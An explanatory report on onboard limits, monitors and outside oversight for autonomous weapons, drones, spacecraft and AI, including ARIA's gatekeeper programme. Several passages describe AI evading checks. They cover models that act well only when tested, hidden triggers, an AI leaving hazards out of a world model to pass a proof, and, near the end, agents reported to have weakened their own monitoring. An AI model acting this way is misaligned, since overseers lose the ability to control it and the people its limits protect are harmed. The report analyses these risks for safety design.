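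Campaigners wanted faster action. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, in calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The coalition called the November result a "watered-down mandate". But the convention works by consensus, so the only alternative in November may have been no mandate.

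### Are limits set in advance a form of human control?

Some writers argue that a person who sets tight limits before launch is already controlling the weapon. The American military lawyer Adam Cook, for example, proposed judging human control by time, geography and discernment, meaning how long the weapon operates, where it operates and how well it distinguishes targets from everything else. On this view, human control does not require a live video feed.

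The argument is strongest when supervision would be superficial. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, each of which dives at its target for six seconds at a random moment during a ten-minute attack. There is a more than 98% chance that at least two dives will overlap, which would force the operator to judge two attacks at once. A commander who spent an hour choosing the area may well have exercised more control over what the drones hit than the operator did.

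However, what is in the area can change after launch. If civilian vehicles enter at random, on average once an hour, the chance that one arrives during a 35-second missile flight is about 1%. During a 2.7-hour search by a weapon like the original Harpy, the chance is 93%.

Limits set in advance therefore do provide control, but that control weakens with time. Even carefully chosen limits can't replace a supervisor's ability to respond to new information, such as a surrender or a ceasefire.

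### Checking a limit that a state can change

If a future treaty required a perimeter, a time limit and a list of permitted targets, each would be an entry in a file on many drones. Someone could add "truck" to the list in seconds without changing how the drone looks.

The December draft provides for no outside inspectors. States would review the legality of their own weapons, share their practices voluntarily and investigate their own incidents. They should also review changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets, but each government would decide whether its own changes were significant.

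Checks within a government can be weak too. The Pentagon's guidelines encourage continuous monitoring of AI systems in use. When GAO surveyed officials working on ten military AI projects, officials on three of them did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

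One remedy would be to give an outsider the key needed to change a limit, but American policy is moving away from outside control. Directive 3000.09 requires that engineers be able to reprogram autonomous weapons quickly, which is sensible for correcting faults but also makes limits easy to loosen. The June memorandum adds that no company may be able to disable or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes coercive measures that the Pentagon took against the AI company Anthropic after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

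A state that wanted to prove its compliance could let inspectors take a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Inspectors could then check whether the software on randomly chosen weapons has the same fingerprint. If the state had altered the software on a tenth of a large stock of drones, checking 29 would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one altered drone. But the state could load different software after the inspectors left. The fingerprint also wouldn't cover the perimeter and time limit, because commanders have to set those for each mission.

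Launch equipment could keep a record of those settings. If each entry included a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, investigators could detect later alterations, provided someone outside the unit held a copy of the latest fingerprint. The record would survive the destruction of a one-way drone, but foreign investigators would see it only if the state handed it over. They might learn more from wreckage, as Ukraine did from the unencrypted computers in Zaporizhzhia, but only until the other side starts encrypting its drones' computers.

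Physical limits are easier to verify than limits set in software. An inspector can measure a fuel tank, calculate the weapon's range and count its warheads. A state could still fit larger tanks, but it would have to modify every weapon, which takes longer than sending out a new file. But measuring a tank or battery does not reveal which vehicles a drone will attack. To check that, inspectors would have to test the recognition software on images the state had never seen, and then trust the state to leave the same software on the drone.

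## Proposals to bound capable AI with a verified gatekeeper

A monitor can keep a vehicle away from a wall because the harm is easy to measure and the physics is well known. Some AI researchers want to use the same arrangement for much more capable systems and for harms that are harder to define. They would let a powerful AI act only through a checker, which would approve a plan only if it came with a mathematical proof that the plan is safe, or at least a calculated limit on the risk.

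*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such designs with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of what could happen if the AI takes an action. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI's behaviour meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

Each component can be weak or strong. The world model may be a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, or a set of equations that experts have audited. The weakest verifiers only run tests, while the strongest produce a proof or a sound upper limit on the chance of failure. The F-16's ground-collision system has a strong model of a small part of the world and a specification that covers only one harm.

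*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) calls the checker a gatekeeper. Its example specification limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

### One decision: passing a parked bus

A driverless van approaches a parked bus at 12 m/s, and its AI proposes to pass 1.5 m from the bus at that speed. Nobody is in sight. A monitor that checks only speed and distance allows the plan because the lane is clear.

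A gatekeeper can also take account of people it cannot see. Suppose its world model includes a person hidden in front of the bus, who may step out at any moment and walk at up to 2 m/s. The specification requires the van to stop before that person can reach its path. The van begins to brake 0.25 s after the person comes into view, and then slows by 6 m/s every second. If $v$ is its speed and $w$ the gap between van and bus, the plan is safe when

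$$0.25 + \frac{v}{6} \le \frac{w}{2}.$$

The left side is the time the van needs to stop, and the right side is the time the person needs to cross the gap. The decision then runs as follows:

1. The sensors and recognition software locate the bus and measure the gap.
2. The AI submits its plan with a proof.
3. The gatekeeper rejects it, because the van needs 2.25 s to stop and the person needs only 0.75 s to cross the gap. It returns a counterexample: if someone steps out when the van is 12 m away, the van hits them at 6 m/s.
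4. The AI proposes to leave a gap of 3 m and slow to 7 m/s. The van can now stop in 1.42 s and the person needs 1.5 s, so the gatekeeper accepts.
5. As the van passes, a monitor compares the sensor readings with the world model. If the road is icier than the model allows, the proof no longer applies and a fallback controller stops the van.

Dalrymple and colleagues would hold a car's fallback to a shorter specification that rests on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The two kinds of checker depend on different things:

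| Step | What must be right for the gatekeeper | What must be right for a speed-and-distance monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Recognition of the bus, the gap and any people | Speed and distance readings |
| Predict | Braking, road grip and how people may move | Braking and road grip |
| Judge | A specification that covers every serious harm | A minimum distance |
| Check | The proof checker | One inequality |
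| Fall back | The brakes, and a safe place to stop | The brakes, and a safe place to stop |

### The case for a gatekeeper

The table does not include the AI that wrote the plan. Even an AI with the goal of hitting a pedestrian would have to submit a plan that passed the check, so the limit holds whatever the AI's goals are. Testing cannot offer this because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a system might detect a test and behave well only during it, and someone could hide a trigger in a model where testers would have almost no chance of finding it.

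The checker can also be far simpler than the AI. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. Engineers can therefore use an AI they don't trust to search for proofs. In 2024 this was partly a forecast, but AI can now write long proofs that a computer can check.

A world model may be simpler than a good policy. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are simpler than a program that plays it well. A regulator could read the model and the specification and dispute their assumptions without understanding the AI's weights.

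The claim about intentions has an important exception, because Dalrymple's plan also uses AI to help write the world model and the specification. An AI that intended harm could leave hidden pedestrians out of the model and then give a valid proof that its plan was safe in that model. People would have to catch the omission. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann accepts that as proof search grows, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully.

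### Can anyone model people or a battlefield?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a proof applies to symbols, not to the physical world. In Dickson's example, engineers used a formal tool to show that the Perseverance rover's onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing on Mars itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Eliminating every software fault would therefore reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

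Dickson also says that supporters of the approach promise failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that this is unfair because the approach requires a measured risk and the specification can contain probabilities.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that a plan is safe when the model is imperfect. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With ten steps per second and an error chance of one in 100,000, this bound is 99.4% over a minute but only 70% over an hour.

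These proposals would give the AI permission for a limited time, after which it must pass a new check or move to a safe state. Each proof then covers a shorter period. However, the risk from 60 one-minute permits still adds up to 70% over the hour, unless fresh observations correct the model between permits.

People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues would include a set of possible behaviours in their model instead of one exact prediction. The plan would have to be safe for all of those behaviours. The van's gatekeeper, for example, requires a plan to be safe for any walking speed up to 2 m/s.

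It is hard to choose a set wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. If the model must also allow for a cyclist who rides out at 6 m/s, the van may pass at no more than 1.5 m/s, even with the 3 m gap. The set is even harder to define for an AI that talks to people. A commenter on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build such a set for human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

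On a battlefield, the enemy would look for behaviour that the designers left out. If the designers tried to include every possible decoy, ambush and surrender, the gatekeeper might be unable to approve any plan. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications favour other settings, in which scientists should already understand the system and be able to measure it, and its future should not depend too heavily on small differences at the start.

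Critics sometimes ask for more modelling than a task needs. The van, for instance, does not need a model of why a person steps into the road. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body for years, when the best simulation in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. A commenter on the essay replied that the proposal included a narrower goal, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain known pathogens. This is a good reply for known dangers, but it does not cover unknown ones.

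Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker needs to predict only one course of events well enough to succeed, whereas a gatekeeper has to limit what happens in every possible course of events. The AI's own model may also be unreadable, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of human behaviour might have to be unreadable too.

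They also reply, more generally, that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this has only "moved it around a bit", since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Both points are right, because writing assumptions down makes them easier to criticise, but the guarantee is still worthless if one of them is false.

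### Missing harms and wrong readings

The van's second plan satisfies the specification, but on many streets a 3 m gap would put the van on the wrong side of the road. The specification covers only people who step out from behind the bus, so the gatekeeper approves a plan that could kill an oncoming motorcyclist. An AI that searches widely for fast plans is more likely to find such an omission than a cautious driver is. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly warn that simple proxies for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises against them.

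A specification that compares harm with what would happen if the AI did nothing must still define "doing nothing". A parked van would simply stay put, but for a van moving at 12 m/s, doing nothing could mean braking, or holding the wheel still until the van hits something. A weapon's specification would also have to permit some deliberate harm and forbid the rest, depending on facts such as whether a crew has surrendered.

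Designers can combine several specifications and use AI to find cases where the specifications conflict. They can also specify the behaviour of the whole machine, which is often easier than specifying its parts. For example, the rule "do not hit anyone" does not require a definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image.

A proof cannot correct errors in how the van detects pedestrians, though. If the recognition software measures a 2 m gap as 3 m, the gatekeeper accepts the second plan. A person can then reach the van's path in one second, while the van is still moving at up to 2.5 m/s. The monitor in step 5 might detect the inconsistency, but only if another sensor or a later image reveals the error.

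One critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The guarantee and the monitor are compatible, because the proof holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is. But the criticism shows how misleading the word "guaranteed" can be.

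### Proofs on a small onboard computer

Checking a finished proof may be quick, but a machine without a communications link also has to find the proof on its own computer. Suppose ten road users each have three choices at each of five moments. There are $3^{50}$, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$, possible combinations, too many for the computer to try one by one. If it takes two seconds to find a proof that covers them all, a van at 12 m/s travels 24 m before the proof is ready.

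Engineers can do much of this work in advance. For the bus, they can prove once that every plan satisfying the inequality is safe, so the onboard computer only has to check the inequality. The gatekeeper is then in effect an ordinary monitor with a better model of the street. New situations that no stored proof covers are harder, because the computer has to search for a proof during operation. The van can stop during the search, but a lander in its final descent cannot.

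Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a given machine matches the one in the proof, since a hidden circuit or a manufacturing defect could make it different. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. That would help against changes made after manufacture, but an outsider would still have to trust or inspect the factory. Ammann lists the same problem among those her programme has yet to solve.

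### ARIA's turn from machines to software

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has committed £59 million to the Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that an AI behind a gatekeeper could outperform existing methods at a task such as balancing an electricity grid. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams received funding for the applications part of the programme.

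In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have trained specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills. The £18 million set aside for the cancelled work went to tools for writing, storing and checking mathematical models and proofs.

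ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects will run to completion, and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme started from the hypothesis, since disproved, that the riskiest AI might not become openly available. This matters because a gatekeeper restrains only an AI whose operator chooses to use one. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society harder to attack.

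It is funding eight projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Software is a more promising subject because engineers can describe a program far more completely than a street. There is also a precedent in an earlier DARPA project, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The project tested resistance to intruders and did not prove that the helicopter would fly safely.

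Work on physical operations continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. Ammann's plan still lists a main controller with a monitor and a backup as a possible later application. But ARIA does not appear to have demonstrated a gatekeeper on a moving machine, and the programme ends in 2027. ARIA says it changed course because of the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that physical gatekeepers fail, though it does make a thorough test of one less likely.

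### Foundation models under a Simplex layer

Zheng and colleagues propose a less ambitious design for vehicles and drones that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models that interpret language and images. They consider complete verification of such a model technically remote, and don't want to make it a condition for using one. In their design, the foundation model helps to interpret the scene and propose actions, but it can influence the machine only while a monitor finds that the safety conditions hold.

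The model first turns sensor data into an explicit description of objects, their positions and their relations to one another. Ordinary software can check that description for contradictions and use it to plan. If a proposed action breaks a rule, a filter blocks or changes it. If the assumptions behind the whole plan fail, the Simplex monitor switches to the fallback, which might stop a car or make a drone hover.

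Unlike a full gatekeeper, this design does not need a new proof for every plan. Some of its monitor's thresholds, such as the level of uncertainty at which the fallback should take over, come from tests. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold is evidence, not a guarantee. They add that a monitor cannot check every property engineers have proved in advance, because some depend on the future or on conditions no sensor measures, and others take too long to calculate.

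They list four unsolved problems. The first is turning instructions such as "maintain a safe distance" into precise rules, when the right distance depends on the weather, the road and the task. A foundation model can suggest a rule, but a logically valid rule may still leave out an exception.

The second is the gap between the description and the world. If the model omits a pedestrian, the planner can reason correctly and still hit the person. Zheng and colleagues want each description to include its uncertainty and supporting evidence, and to report "unknown" when the evidence is too weak. That would help when a figure is blurred, but not when the software confidently classifies a person as part of the bus.

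The third problem is combining evidence about separate parts into a conclusion about the whole machine. Zheng and colleagues warn against merging different kinds of evidence, such as a proof about the brakes, a failure rate for the camera and a record of past interventions, into a single confidence score. The fourth is keeping the conclusion valid when the model, the surroundings or the task changes. An update that leaves a component's tested interface intact might need only a local check, while a new way of describing the scene could invalidate much of the earlier evidence.

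Zheng and colleagues would begin with tasks where software can independently check the answer, such as translating code or verifying a small component that blocks forbidden actions. They would move on to whole machines later, and to unrestricted general-purpose models last. They also want operators to learn why the monitor intervened and which assumption failed. A machine that has lost its link can record this, but nobody can use the record until the machine reconnects or is recovered.

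## What the cases share and where they differ

No gatekeeper has a track record on a moving machine yet, but many simpler onboard limits do. The table compares them on the five questions from the opening section.

| Case | Measurable harm? | Can the monitor observe it? | Independent? | Safe fallback? | Who can change the limit? | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS on the F-16 | Yes, height | Yes, with GPS and a map | Of the pilot, not of the wiring | Climb | Pilot | 12 jets and 13 pilots saved by 2023 |
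| AI agents on the X-62A | Partly | Mostly | Yes, pilots aboard | Pilot takes over | Engineers, between flights | 27 intercepts in eight flights |
| Simulated docking | Yes, speed | Yes, exactly | Agents came to rely on it | Slow down | Researchers | In one setup, 96% success with the monitor, 19% without |
| Rocket termination | Yes, impact point | Yes, two kinds of sensor | Yes, own processors and batteries | Destruction, if nobody is aboard | Safety staff, before launch | In use since 2017; Starship broke up late in 2023 |
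| Civilian drone geofences | Yes, position | Not when spoofed | Safeguard yes, DJI no | Stop or land | Manufacturer | Safeguard missed no crossings in tests; DJI dropped its hard blocks |
| American scatterable mines | Only time, not the victim | Yes, with a clock | Partly, timer and battery | Explode or go dead | Crew, before launch | None live after almost 67,000 tests; 1,977 found in one sector of Kuwait |
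| M85 bomblet | Yes, a dud | No sensor, only a fuse | No, shared detonator | Explode | Nobody | 1.1% duds in tests, almost 11% in Lebanon |
| Weapons with target profiles | No | Only a resemblance | Often one classifier for both | Don't attack | Crews, software suppliers | Little evidence on false alarms |
| Spacecraft safe mode | Yes, power and heat | Usually | Often a backup computer | Wait | Engineers, by radio | New Horizons back at work in three days |
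| Landers | Yes, height | Misjudged it | No | None near the ground | Engineers, before launch | Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R crashed |
| Navy drone boats | Partly, distance | Not whether stopping is safe | Boats share software | Idle, in open water | Operators, remotely | Over a dozen idled at once |
| Galaxy 15 | Yes, uncontrolled transmission | Nothing checked for lost commands | No, needed the failed command unit | Radio silence | Nobody after the fault | Out of control for eight months |

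The last column mixes rescues, test counts and crashes, so it supports only rough comparisons. The X-62A also had safety pilots who could intervene, which a jammed drone lacks. FlightGlobal reports that they did not have to do so in the practice dogfights.

### Height is easier to limit than meaning

Limits on physical quantities have a better record than limits that depend on recognising a target. Auto GCAS needs only the height above the terrain, and a rocket's termination unit needs only the point where the rocket would fall. No weapon in the table that has to recognise its target has a comparable record. Armies rarely publish these records, though, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

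Learned software is only part of the reason, because identifying objects was already hard before anyone used neural networks for it. The Patriot missile system follows fixed if-then rules, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American AI policy group ARI. A Patriot battery still misidentified a British Tornado jet in 2003 and shot it down.

There are exceptions in both directions. Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R only had to estimate their height correctly, but both got it wrong and crashed. A crude target profile can be good enough where there is little else that a weapon could mistake for a target. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) thought that militaries could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles in places without civilians, such as under the sea, if they tightly restricted the time and area of use.

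### Failures that better sensors would not have prevented

A monitor with wrong information about its situation can fail even if its software works perfectly. That happened to both landers, and it happens to a spoofed drone. Better sensors would not have prevented three of the other failures in the table. The F-16 that crashed in December 2014 had accurate information, but its monitor was disabled. In April 2023, Starship's termination system correctly issued its command, but the charges were too weak to break up the rocket promptly. An M85 bomblet has no information about its situation.

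A monitor is often less independent of the system it protects than the design diagram shows. In May 2023 an F-16 lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after taking off in South Korea. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), the fault disabled the inertial navigation, Auto GCAS, the horizon lines on the head-up display and the radio in less than 30 seconds. The pilot was in cloud, could not tell which way was up, and ejected 710 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS can work when the pilot is unconscious, but it still depends on the aircraft's wiring. Because the radio failed too, the pilot lost the monitor and any outside help together.

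That December, another F-16 crashed off the South Korean coast after its navigation system and backup both failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024).

Rocket termination units come closest to independence, because they have their own batteries, processors and sensors. Independence can also fail when a learned policy comes to rely on its monitor. In *Learning When to Act*, a simulated quadcopter strayed about three times as far from its intended state when researchers removed the monitor and its penalty.

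### Tests, service and opponents

The M85 failed about ten times as often in Lebanon as in tests, and the mines in Kuwait also fell far short of their test record, but Auto GCAS rescues have at least matched the projections. Differences in what the tests exercised probably explain this. Auto GCAS crews flew the escape manoeuvre towards real mountains, while the M85 testers fired onto hard gravel, which left the self-destruct mechanism almost untested.

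A limit can still be useful even if its failure rate in the field is high. King and colleagues found that the M85 failed significantly less often than American bomblets without a self-destruct mechanism. They could not tell how much of the difference came from the mechanism and how much from the M85's design, age, storage and manufacture.

Any recorded rate is harder to interpret when there is an opponent. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 Ukrainian drones that entered the country's airspace between March and November 2026, six of which came down there. Ukraine had sent thousands against nearby targets in Russia. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% strayed into Estonia.

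How reassuring that figure is depends on why the drones strayed. Herem listed both route-setting mistakes and Russian interference as causes. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) adds that flights of up to 1,000 km can magnify small navigation errors. In March it was unclear whether Russia was redirecting the drones or only protecting its ports. By May, Lithuania's foreign minister was accusing Russia of redirecting them "deliberately", according to WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026). The rate is a fair guide to future flights if drones stray by chance, but if Russia chooses which ones to divert, the rate may be low only because Russia has not tried harder.

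An attacker may also want to trigger a limit rather than disable it. Whoever ran the spoofing transmitters near the Kremlin apparently wanted the drones' geofences to activate in the wrong place.

### The case for relying on limits

The best argument for replacing outside oversight with onboard limits is that some limits hold whatever the policy does. A drone loaded with three munitions cannot drop a fourth, even if its policy is faulty, hacked or pursuing an unintended goal.

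Scharre makes this argument more precise with the term "damage potential", the damage an autonomous system could do before a person can correct it. For a weapon, it depends on how hazardous the task is, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach. If a weapon is out of contact, correction may have to wait until the mission ends. Designers can still shorten the mission, reduce the ammunition and restrict the reach.

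By this measure, Harpy is less dangerous than a reusable radar-hunting drone with the same recognition software, because the reusable drone could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

### A drone with 20 minutes, 10 square kilometres and three munitions

Suppose a drone flies at 30 m/s, carries fuel for two hours and has room for eight munitions. Its commander allows it 20 minutes, 10 square kilometres around the launch point and three munitions. Ignoring wind, the limits have these effects:

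| Limits in force | Time | Ground within reach | Munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only fuel and carrying capacity | 2 hours | 146,600 km² | 8 |
| Timer and reduced load, geofence defeated | 20 minutes | 4,070 km² | 3 |
| All limits | 20 minutes | 10 km² | 3 |

Together, the limits rule out more than 99.99% of the ground the drone could otherwise reach. If spoofing defeats the geofence, the timer still keeps the drone within 36 km of its launch point.

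The limits also keep the expected harm low. If each munition endangers people within 15 metres, it affects about 700 square metres, and three affect 0.02% of the permitted area. If 2,000 people were spread evenly over the permitted area, three munitions dropped at random would endanger 0.4 people on average.

But people gather in groups. The same limits allow the drone to hit a full bus, a clinic and a queue for water. With 40 people at each, the strikes would endanger 120, almost 300 times the average, and the monitor would record no violation. The harm can also spread beyond the area. A munition might ignite a chemical store upwind of a town, or kill soldiers who have surrendered and so wreck a ceasefire.

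The average outcome applies to a policy that makes random mistakes, but a capable policy with a badly chosen objective makes systematic ones. For example, if training rewarded it for stopping traffic, it might learn to strike wherever the most vehicles gather. Limits remove options, but a policy that searches well can find the most extreme of those that remain, much as the docking agents flew along the edge of their speed limit. The more capable the policy, the more its commander has to plan for the worst outcome the limits permit instead of the average one.

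A limit on target types would exclude the bus only if the drone recognised it as a bus. A gatekeeper has a similar weakness because its proof covers only the harms in its specification.

Defenders of onboard limits can reply that a commander should choose an area where even the worst outcome is tolerable, such as a stretch of empty sea. This is a strong reply, and it is why limits can largely replace supervision of an uncrewed rocket over the ocean. But it depends on the area staying empty. If civilian vehicles enter at random, on average once an hour, there is a 28% chance that at least one arrives during the 20 minutes.

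An outside supervisor could also reduce the harm from a mistake. Scharre argues that a person may not notice a failure until it has happened but can still keep it from continuing. An operator who saw the drone hit the bus could stop it before it struck the clinic and the queue. A drone with only one munition would limit the damage equally without needing a link, but would be less useful. Neither arrangement would save the people on the bus, because that would require a person or system to recognise the bus before the first strike.

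### Limits that a policy can influence

The cap on damage is firm only if the policy cannot affect the limits that enforce it. The number of munitions is one such limit, because software cannot add a fourth in flight. A timer is almost as firm if it has its own clock and battery, cuts power to the motor directly and takes no input from the policy's computer.

Fuel is a looser limit than it seems, because a policy can make it last longer by flying more slowly, and designers tend to provide more than a single mission needs. The Army Shadow drone that flew away from Fort Huachuca during a 2017 training flight lost contact with its ground station almost immediately after launch, according to DSIAC's *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree* (2017). Its software should have brought it back or made it circle while it tried to reconnect, but it ended up in a tree 623 miles away.

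CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado* gives the Shadow's range as about 134 miles and its endurance as eight or nine hours. The range is presumably the distance at which soldiers can control the drone, rather than how far it can fly on its fuel. The drone probably ran out of fuel, but only after flying nearly five times the stated range. The Army had searched around the base and concluded that the drone had probably disintegrated there, but a hiker found it in Colorado nine days after it disappeared.

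A battery is no limit at all if the machine can recharge it, as Galaxy 15's solar panels showed.

Geofences and target lists are even weaker when they share a computer, a sensor or a classifier with the policy. If the network that steers a drone also estimates its position, the policy affects the geofence without changing its code. A policy that can write to the files that store the limit could change the limit itself. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents had weakened their own monitoring while following routine instructions, according to an ABC News report published by The Pulse of NH (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

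Designers can make a software limit harder to override by running it on a separate processor that the policy cannot write to, as rocket engineers do. This protects the rule but not the measurements it relies on. Physical limits such as fuel, time and ammunition restrict how much a weapon can do, but they apply equally whether the target is a bus or a missile launcher. A limit that distinguishes between these targets depends on perception, and a learned policy often shares that perception or can influence it.

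### The same flaw in thousands of machines

A limit on each machine does not limit the whole fleet. If an army launches 5,000 of the drones in the example, they carry 15,000 munitions in total. Scharre wants armies to add up the damage that all identical weapons operating at one time could do, because a software flaw in one is probably in all of them.

Even without a shared flaw, a small failure rate adds up across a large number of machines, as it did with the bomblets in Lebanon. A shared flaw also changes how the failures are distributed. Suppose each of the 5,000 drones has a 1% chance of attacking a wrong target. If the errors are independent, about 50 drones will do so, nearly always between 35 and 65. Now suppose instead that they all share a flaw triggered by a condition that occurs on one day in 100, such as unusual light after a dust storm. The average is still 50, but on 99 days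 out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and on the other day all 5,000 drones attack a wrong target. Testers who flew the drones on 100 random days would have a 37% chance of never seeing the problem.

Scharre gives a real example of a trigger that nobody had tested. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. A 2026 commentary in Small Wars Journal contrasts the Patriot accident of 2003, a failure in one battery's identification system, with an error in an AI model, which would recur in every unit running it.

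Outside oversight can also fail across a whole fleet. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis treated the affected junctions as four-way stops but sometimes asked a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. The requests created a backlog, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency routes in a disaster.

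A rough calculation shows how quickly such a system can run out of people to answer requests. If 500 cars each request help once every ten hours, and each answer takes a minute, one person can handle all the requests. If a blackout makes every car request help once every six minutes, the company needs more than 80 people at once.

An army can limit the damage from a shared flaw by launching its drones in batches. If the 5,000 drones go out 100 at a time, and someone checks the results before each new launch, the flaw can misdirect 300 munitions rather than 15,000 before anyone notices. Jamming cannot prevent the check because it happens between missions. But the check takes time that an army under attack may not have, and it fails if the drones leave no evidence of what they hit.
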